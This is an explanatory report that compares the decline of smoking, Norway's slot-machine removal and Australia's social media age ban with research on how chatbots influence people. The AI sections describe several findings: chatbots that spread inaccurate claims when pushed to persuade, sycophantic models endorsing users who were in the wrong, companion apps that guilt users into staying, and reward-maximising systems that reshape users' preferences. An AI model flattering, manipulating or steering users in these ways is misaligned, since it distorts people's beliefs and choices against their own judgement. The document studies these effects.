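In Gallup's polls, smoking peaked at 45 percent of U.S. adults in 1954. *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026) gives figures from the official series, which starts later: 42.4 percent in 1965, 9.9 percent in 2024 and a preliminary 9.1 percent in 2025. The smoking rate took about 40 years to halve and about 20 more to halve again.

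Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so millions of people already smoked by the time the harm became clear. In 1950 research teams in the United States and Britain compared lung cancer patients with other patients and found far more heavy smokers among those with lung cancer. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the evidence and promoted filters, which many smokers assumed were safer. Cigarette consumption began its long decline only after January 1964, when the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968.

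From 1967, American broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give airtime to messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7 percent in three years. In 1971, a federal law banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. Most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared too, and consumption rose slightly. There was no comparison group, but the timing suggests that the warnings had reduced smoking more than the advertisements had increased it.

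### Price, information and norms

Fortune (2026) attributes the long decline in smoking to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and changes in social acceptability. These causes are hard to separate because they strengthen one another. For example, voters who have come to dislike smoking are more willing to tax it.

Economists describe the effect of price with an elasticity, ε:

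Q2/Q1 = (P2/P1)^ε

In 1994 Gary Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy estimated that the price elasticity of demand for cigarettes was about −0.4 in the short run and −0.75 in the long run, when people have had time to change their habits. The real price of a pack roughly tripled between 1963 and 2015. Assuming constant elasticity, that would reduce consumption by 36 percent using the short-run estimate and by 56 percent using the long-run estimate. Consumption per adult actually fell by about 75 percent. This rough calculation suggests that price accounts for a large part of the decline, but that other causes also contributed a good deal.

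The timing supports this. Between 1965 and 1980, smoking fell from 42 to about 33 percent of adults even though cigarettes became cheaper in real terms.

David Cutler and Edward Glaeser estimated the effect of information in *Why Do Europeans Smoke More than Americans?* Europeans smoked more despite higher prices and stricter rules. Cutler and Glaeser attributed almost half of the gap to Europeans being less likely to believe that smoking was harmful. Their comparison cannot show why the beliefs differed, and smokers may play down the danger to justify their habit.

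Norms are the hardest of the three to measure. In *Youth Smoking, Cigarette Prices, and Anti-Smoking Sentiment* (2008), Philip DeCicca and colleagues used surveys to estimate how strongly residents of each American state disapproved of smoking. After they controlled for this disapproval, cigarette prices no longer had a clear effect on whether young people smoked, although they still affected how much young smokers consumed. Some of the apparent effect of taxes on young people may therefore come from the disapproval that made those taxes possible.

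Smoke-free laws became easier to defend in the 1980s, when researchers linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. Smoking had been seen as a risk that smokers chose to take with their own health, but it now looked like a harm to colleagues and children. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz (2002) reviewed studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that these workplaces reduced the share of workers who smoked by 3.8 percentage points.

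People also applied the new standard where no law required it. The share of American households that did not allow smoking at home rose from 43 percent in the early 1990s to 83 percent in 2010–11. Among households with a smoker, it rose from about 10 to 46 percent. Many smokers had accepted a rule against their own habit, which is better evidence of a moral change than a fall in sales. But in Nickel and colleagues' terms, this may be a new judgement rather than a new value, because parents had always wanted to protect their children and had now learned that smoke could harm them.

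### Where the demand for nicotine went

Some of the demand for cigarettes has moved to other products. The American Lung Association reports that cigarette smoking fell from 10.8 to 9.9 percent of American adults between 2023 and 2024, while total tobacco use stayed the same. Almost 19 percent of adults used at least one tobacco product in 2024, so about half of these users did not smoke cigarettes. About 7 percent of adults vaped in 2025. Nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip, are also spreading quickly. Shipments of Zyn, the leading brand in the United States, rose from about 385 million cans in 2023 to about 580 million in 2024.

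Vaping also attracted people who might never have smoked. *Notes from the Field*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that vaping among young people rose sharply in 2017–2018 and later declined, and that some of those young people are now old enough to appear in surveys of adults.

Still, most of the demand disappeared. In 2024, 19 percent used a tobacco product of any kind, less than half the 42 percent who smoked cigarettes in 1965. Smoking had already fallen to about 20 percent by 2007, when e-cigarettes had barely reached the United States, so they cannot explain the first four decades of decline, though they may explain much of what has happened since.

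### Norway removes its slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in grocery stores, shopping centres and bus stations. As more people sought help for gambling problems, the government decided to give the state company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on gambling machines. The private operators fought the decision through three levels of Norwegian courts and lost. In July 2006, while the case was still in court, the government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes. The government had the machines removed at the end of June 2007.

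The replacements arrived mainly from 2009 onward. There were about a fifth as many, and players needed a personal card, so the system could enforce a maximum loss. Players could also set lower limits or exclude themselves.

*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) uses twice-yearly surveys of 1,000 people to estimate how many Norwegians had taken part in each kind of gambling in the past year.

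| Percentage who took part | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1 | 76.3 | 72.7 |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Foreign websites | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Some players moved to bingo halls, which still had similar machines, or to foreign websites, but far fewer than had given up slot machines. Revenue followed a similar pattern. In 2005 slot machines brought in about 5.3 billion kroner, 45 percent of the industry's 11.7 billion. By 2008 total revenue had fallen by 3.8 billion. Other games therefore earned about 1.5 billion more than in 2005, just over a quarter of what the machines used to earn, and some of that growth might have happened anyway.

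Problem gambling fell too. Calls to the national helpline dropped from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. The share of adults with at least a moderate gambling problem fell from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 3.0 percent in 2013, though the surveys used somewhat different methods. By 2019 it had risen to 4.5 percent, after online gambling on phones had spread. The Norwegian reform reduced the harm from one product for about ten years but did not prevent a new product from causing similar harm.

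The study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers worked for the Norwegian gambling regulator. Gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark during this period, but rose in Finland and Iceland. The fall in slot machine use itself was too large and sudden for a general trend to explain.

Smaller restrictions had mixed results. The review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* describes research on Norwegian teenagers after the ban on banknotes. The share who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times, so slowing payment seems to have affected the heaviest players most. South Australia removed 2,168 machines but left many others in place, so players could switch to another machine. *Using the Synthetic Control Method*, a study of gambling bans and crime, reports that only 7.5 percent of the people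 surveyed there changed how they gambled.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. Children and parents face no penalties. In principle, such a law could break a collective trap by making all under-16s leave at the same time.

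*Early days, early insights* (2026), from the national online safety regulator eSafety, describes a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and about three months afterwards. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, because children can watch some content without an account or borrow somebody else's. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives figures from the same regulator that show a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. The starting figures differ, so they probably come from different samples or questions.

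Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should differ only in whether the ban applies to them, so a sudden difference in social media use at that age would probably be an effect of the ban. The study found no clear difference after three months, but it was designed to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use and could easily have missed a smaller effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. This hints at some effect, but with only 408 teenagers in the study, it could also be chance.

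Peer influence may explain why the law had so little effect. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that about 25 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were following the ban after four months, and only about 5 percent two months later. Teenagers said they would follow it only if two out of three of their peers did, and they thought that those who followed it were less popular, so even willing teenagers had reason to give up. According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, 22 percent of those in the same research who still used the platforms said an adult or older sibling had helped them open a new account after they lost the old one.

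eSafety's survey showed one early sign that norms might change. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, a much larger drop than in actual use. Fewer children also thought that those without it were missing out. But eSafety asked these questions before Bursztyn and colleagues saw adherence collapse, so the change may not have lasted.

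Children's well-being hardly changed, but most of them were still using the platforms, so this result is weak evidence about whether leaving would help them. The share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent.

A year after the law took effect, the regulator was investigating five platforms. According to The Queenslander's *'I went from 15 to 53'* (2026), TikTok received the first fine, A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents. Meta said it had removed 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram profiles. Parliament has also passed a broader law that, from November 2027, will require online services to protect children from some harmful content and let users turn off algorithmic feeds.

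Other countries have followed without waiting for better results. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, reported in July that France had passed a ban for under-15s, due to take effect by September 2026, and that Britain planned one for under-16s in spring 2027. Brazil has taken a milder approach. Since March 2026, according to the American radio station WDEZ, Brazilian law has required users under 16 to link their accounts to a guardian and has banned features such as infinite scroll. Denmark and Austria have also announced bans.

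### What reversal needed

In the two successful cases, people could measure the harm. Doctors could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, and Norwegian officials could see how many gamblers asked for help. The average harm from social media is smaller and more disputed, so it is harder to persuade teenagers, or parents who help them open new accounts, that the ban is worth following.

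Reversal also required that enough people wanted to object and were free to do so. Even at the peak of smoking, more than half of American adults did not smoke, and they could publish evidence, sue companies and vote for smoke-free laws. About four in five Norwegians did not play slot machines. Falling approval of sports betting suggests that similar opposition is forming in the United States. In contrast, a large majority of Australian teenagers use social media.

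Objectors then needed an institution that could act. The Norwegian government could order machines out of shops and check that they were gone. Australia's regulator depends on platforms to find and remove their own users, which shrinks their audience. No single institution led American tobacco control. Congress, state governments, courts and employers acted at different times, and the tobacco companies fought them for decades.

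That is partly why reversals have taken such different lengths of time. Norway had a slot machine market in 2001 and removed the machines about six years later, and most players then stopped almost at once. Australia's law has been in force for one year and has not yet reversed the habit. Cigarette consumption peaked 13 years after the first strong medical studies, and smoking took 61 years after the Surgeon General's report to fall to 9 percent. According to a later Surgeon General's report, smoking killed more than 20 million Americans in the first 50 of those 61 years.

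## What conversational AI has been shown to change so far

Chatbots are much newer than cigarettes or slot machines. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. More than a billion people now use AI, and ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary conversations with chatbots.

Researchers can randomly assign people to conversations with a chatbot and record every word, which they could not do with Brazilian soap operas. The evidence on how far a chatbot can move an opinion in ten minutes is therefore better than the evidence for most earlier technologies. There is much less evidence on lasting change, and nobody can yet observe what decades of chatbot use will do to a population's values.

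### Arguing about politics with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The model argued for a position on a policy statement in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments measured stated opinions about particular policies, not votes or general standards of right and wrong.

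In the British experiments, the average chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points, and talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British experiments were much larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the chatbots in several ways to find out what made them persuasive.

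| Change to the chatbot | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts which will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

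A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than what developers did to it after its initial training. A small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o when a second model picked its replies. Personalisation, which many people feared most, made little difference.

Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's terms, this looks more like belief-based persuasion than a change in preferences.

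Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims accurate overall, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use information. In the most persuasive conditions, which shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 percent were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information persuaded people no better. David Rand, a senior author of the research, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead by omission.

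Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before real elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The candidate's opponents moved more than supporters did. Trump supporters shifted almost four points towards Harris, while the average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten points (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*).

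The gap is probably because Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates. The shift was also in double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Similarly, X's algorithm changed opinions on current issues but not party identity.

These points can't be compared with the persuasion rates for Fox News, which count votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing seven leading models and standard campaign advertisements in the same way, with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive. Their results differed from those of the two earlier studies on whether asking a model for information makes it more persuasive, so the effect may depend on the model.

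### Better than the experts, but fading

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

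Speed explains much of this. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' sense of whether a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

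Another experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policies. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policies, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

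The earlier studies fit this pattern, in which most of a single conversation's effect on opinion wears off. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect in the British experiments. By ten months, about a seventh was left. The remaining effect matters because participants who were only being polite to the researchers would have had no reason to give the same answer the following year.

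### Paid participants and ordinary voters

The effects in these experiments are probably larger than they would be in daily life, because the researchers paid people to have a long political conversation that few voters would choose to have. Participants had also signed up for such studies, and people who would never do so may react differently. During the conversation, no rival campaigns, sceptical friends or entertainment competed for their attention.

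Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to chat with its model. If 2 percent of them talk for as long as the participants did, and each moves by 10 points, the average opinion across the million moves by 0.2 points. If 40 percent of the effect remains a month later, the shift is 0.08 points, and a chatbot run by the other side could offset some of that.

Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have put them on their guard or led some to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A voter who asks a chatbot a casual question about tax may not react in either way.

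The experiments could also understate how much chatbots influence people in ordinary life, because many people talk to the same chatbot every day. If small shifts accumulate faster than they fade, a chatbot's casual remarks over a year could change someone's views more than one nine-minute argument. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research, and none of the persuasion experiments described here answers it.

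### Flattery and the wish to apologise

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, and the answers can be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When given 2,000 stories from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

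Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, those whose model had taken their side felt about one point more in the right than the others on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

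In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply, and the effects on willingness to make amends were two to three times as large. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75 percent of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered. Telling people that a reply came from a human, when an AI had written it, made no clear difference to its influence.

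People rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair".

The study by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The half-point gap is therefore the difference between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. Some of it may come from the critical model making people more apologetic than they would have been without any advice.

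Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after one interaction, so nobody knows how many participants later apologised or went back to the model. The results do not show a change in values either. A man who decides that he was right to miss his sister's wedding may still believe that people should apologise when they are wrong. In Nickel and colleagues' terms, he has changed a judgement about one case. If he is told he was right after every quarrel for ten years, his belief about apologising might weaken, but testing that would take a very different experiment.

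### Companions and loneliness

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship or romance, so researchers have studied their use over weeks rather than minutes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the companion had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, people who chatted reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.

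The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and would almost certainly have missed one as small as the benefit of leaving Facebook.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a follow-up four weeks later, which found, also contrary to expectations, that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. But the researchers had assigned people to use a companion whether or not they wanted one. Someone who seeks one out after a divorce may become attached in a way that a recruited participant does not.

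A larger randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomised only whether people used text or voice and what they talked about. Participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

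Self-selection is also a problem in much of the other research. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reviews evidence that companions can ease loneliness and distress, but that intensive use is associated with lower well-being, particularly among people with little offline support. Most of the studies it reviews relied on interviews and surveys of people who had chosen to use a companion.

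There is better evidence that companion apps can keep people talking. An audit of six apps, also summarised in the 2026 paper, found that five responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In an experiment, these tactics significantly increased engagement. As with slot machines, people may use the apps for longer without valuing them more.

### Writing and speech

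A chatbot can also influence people by helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to suggest sentences favouring one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their views in a survey afterwards also shifted towards it. Most did not notice the bias. In later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

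These experiments are randomised, so the assistant clearly caused the change. The change was in opinion on one question, measured within minutes. The method of influence is unusual because someone who accepts a suggested sentence has, in a sense, made the argument themselves, and may come to believe it for that reason.

Studies of speech cover far more people but provide much weaker evidence. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube, and later of podcasts. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so there is no good comparison group. Speakers may also have been reading chatbot-written scripts, or may have picked the words up from colleagues.

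Even a perfect study of this kind would reveal little about values, because a lecturer who now "delves into" a subject may approve and disapprove of the same things as before. It might provide some evidence about how values could spread, if Bowles is right that people acquire preferences much as they acquire an accent. If people pick up words from chatbots in unscripted conversation, chatbots may influence them more like a friend than a broadcaster, though this is still speculation.

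### A week of ordinary conversations

Experiments show how chatbots can affect people, but not how often they do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They focused on whether a user might come to believe something false, make a value judgement that is not really their own, or act against their own values.

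To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as most coding requests. A stronger model then rated the rest for each kind of distortion, with the potential marked as none, mild, moderate or severe. For values, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a moral question would count as mild, while writing "I only trust your ethical guidance" would count as severe. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* gives the approximate rates.

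| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 115 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

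On questions of values, users typically asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude gave a firm verdict and users accepted it, rarely pushing back. Claude seldom had to press its view because users had asked for it.

These figures describe opportunities for harm, but the researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample.

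That last result is weak evidence that users' values aren't changing. The method could detect a change in values only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. People whose values have shifted will usually feel that the new ones are right, so they will have no reason to complain.

The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. For value judgements, moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones. If the model had rated one in ten moderate cases too high, that alone could account for nearly all the severe cases. The study covers one company's product, and that company helped produce it and has an interest in the answer, though few outsiders could have obtained the data. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone over time.

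A second sample, of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, suggests why the problem might persist. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval was below average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but not when they had come to believe something false. Potential distortion also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be the models, a change in who was giving feedback, or users becoming more willing to discuss their private lives.

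### Conduct, values, persistence, reach and intention

Conversational AI can change what people do, at least on a small scale. In a randomised experiment, it made people give more to charity. The evidence that it has also led people to send messages they later regretted comes from observation of a few dozen cases.

Stated opinions on policies, candidates and who was to blame for a quarrel changed more. None of the main experiments measured people's general standards of right and wrong before and after they used a chatbot. Anthropic's analysis came closest to studying values, but it measured how often people let a chatbot make a moral judgement for them, not whether doing so changed their values.

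Researchers have good measurements of how long the effect lasts only for political persuasion, where about a seventh of it remained for most of a year. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after a few months, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the effect of flattery lasted.

A billion or more people use AI, but we don't know how many of them each effect reaches. Few will ever spend nine minutes with a chatbot that someone has instructed to change their vote, while many more will ask one about personal conflicts, such as whether they were right to be angry with their mother.

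In the persuasion experiments, the researchers chose the direction of influence. Flattery arises less deliberately, because developers have trained models partly on the answers that people rate highly, and people rate agreement highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged replies that take over a user's judgement. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared.

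## Where advanced AI differs from earlier technologies

Many of the ways a chatbot can influence people have precedents. Canvassers fit their arguments to the person at the door, the television network Globo could reach most of Brazil in one evening, and social platforms learn from users' clicks. AI combines these abilities. It can also make decisions on a user's behalf, which could change how people live without first changing what they believe or want.

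### Five points of comparison

The closest precedent for content made for one person is the recommender system, which picks from existing posts, whereas a language model can write a new one. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical virtual romantic partner that asks a user about a political debate and then casts doubt on one candidate in words chosen for that user. A campaign volunteer could do the same, but no campaign could send a volunteer to every voter. The difference is one of degree and has so far been modest. In the British experiments, information about the individual user added only 0.4 points to a chatbot's effect.

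A chatbot differs in kind from a broadcast such as a soap opera because it can respond to a person's objections. Human canvassers can do this too, which makes them the closest precedent, and AI differs from them in degree. Burtell and Woodside point out that AI can draft many replies and pick the most promising, and that it does not tire or have a reputation to protect. It could also raise a subject more often. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may wait months for the next appointment, but a chatbot could bring it up every day. Burtell and Woodside also give reasons why AI might persuade less well. It has no body language and no first-hand experience of the things it recommends, such as food, and people may feel less need to conform to a machine than to their neighbours. If Bowles's comparison with accents is right, this weaker pressure to conform could matter a lot.

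Television took about two decades to reach most Brazilian households, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years. The nearest precedents are earlier waves of computing, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that people have adopted each wave faster than the last. AI's faster spread is also a difference of degree, and is partly due to most users already owning a phone. The speed matters because societies are slow to correct mistakes, as the long decline of smoking showed.

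A few AI models reach very many people, and their reach differs only in degree from that of a dominant broadcaster such as Globo. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that if much of a population consults similar systems, people's decisions will become correlated in ways that do not reflect their different values. How far this goes depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar and how personalised their answers are, and how often people act on the advice. Everyone who watched a novela knew what the neighbours had seen, and a critic could record it, but chatbots answer in private, so a bias may become visible only when someone collects thousands of answers. Personalised feeds already combined central control and private delivery to some extent.

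The closest precedents for AI systems that act for their users are lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Before AI, only the rich could hand over so many small decisions, so this kind of delegation is new for most people. Suppose a man lets an AI system do the household's shopping, and it looks for cheap meals. After a year the family eats half as much meat, though no one in it has changed their preferences, beliefs or view of what the neighbours accept. The man's purchases no longer reveal much about what he wants.

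People can delegate decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they routinely do so while keeping the power to change the objectives and the rules. It argues that the danger is losing that power permanently. Sharma and colleagues similarly treat an individual user's deference to AI as disempowering only if it distorts the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

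### Optimising for tastes that can change

Developers usually train AI systems to satisfy users' preferences as if those preferences were fixed. If a system can also change those preferences, it may score better by doing so than by satisfying the ones users already have.

Suppose a developer trains an app to maximise a user's total satisfaction over 30 days. If the app serves the user's present taste, satisfaction is 6 a day, for a total of 180. If it instead spends the first ten days on content the user likes less, satisfaction is only 4 a day, but the user's taste gradually shifts towards something easier to satisfy. Satisfaction is then 9 a day for the other twenty days, and the total is 10 × 4 + 20 × 9 = 220. An app that maximises the total will therefore shift the user's taste, even though nobody instructed it to do so.

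The user would object to the second path at sign-up, because they would rate its last twenty days at only 2 each. The path would then be worth 10 × 4 + 20 × 2 = 80, less than half of the first path's 180. By the end of the month, the user may disagree. If their taste has changed so that they rate each day of the first path at 3 and each of the ten days of transition at 7, the first path is worth 90 and the second 250. In this example, each path scores higher than the other when the user judges both by the taste that path leaves them with.

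Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. In the standard model of a decision-making system, the system is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). They add the person's state of mind θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes

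Rθ(s, a, s′)

and an action can now change θ as well as s. The same event can therefore earn different rewards depending on whose θ does the judging. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every θ that the person could come to have.

They also prove that planning further ahead can lead a system to change a user's tastes. In the example, serving the present taste for n days yields 6n, while shifting it yields 40 + 9 × (n − 10), or 9n − 50. The second is larger once n reaches 17, so an app that maximises the total will shift the user's taste if it plans three weeks ahead, but not if it plans only two. The theorem covers a simplified case with two possible states of mind and no way back to the original one. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximises the sum of moment-by-moment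 rewards over a long enough period will cause the change.

Systems that optimise for short-term results also carry risks. Clickbait attracts attention at first but later disappoints people, so only a system that optimises for longer-term results is rewarded for avoiding it. This is one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible yardsticks and find a weakness in each.

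| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards turning the user into someone easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The user at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| The user at each moment, if the system leaves the development of their preferences unchanged | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
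| The user now, ignoring all later effects | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set of preferences that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version of the user, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing passes |

Most people will approve if the app spends ten days on dull violin exercises and the user comes to love playing, but not if it spends them on conspiracy videos and the user becomes a believer. The totals of 180, 220 and 80 could be the same in both cases, so they are not enough to decide which yardstick is right. Anyone who prefers one yardstick is relying on a view about which changes are good.

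Developers cannot avoid choosing which of a user's judgements to train a system on, even if they never make the choice deliberately. Training on clicks uses the user's judgement at each moment, while training on ratings given after reading an answer uses something closer to the user's judgement at the end. Such ratings reward any answer that wins people over, which Carroll and colleagues suggest may help to explain why AI systems flatter users.

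Earlier simulations show how the incentive might work in a recommender system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement pushed users' tastes towards the same point, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly. When users saw random items, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. The researchers treated this drift as "natural" and measured how far each recommender pulled users from it. By that measure, the long-run recommender was 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40 percent worse than a third recommender penalised for causing unnatural shifts.

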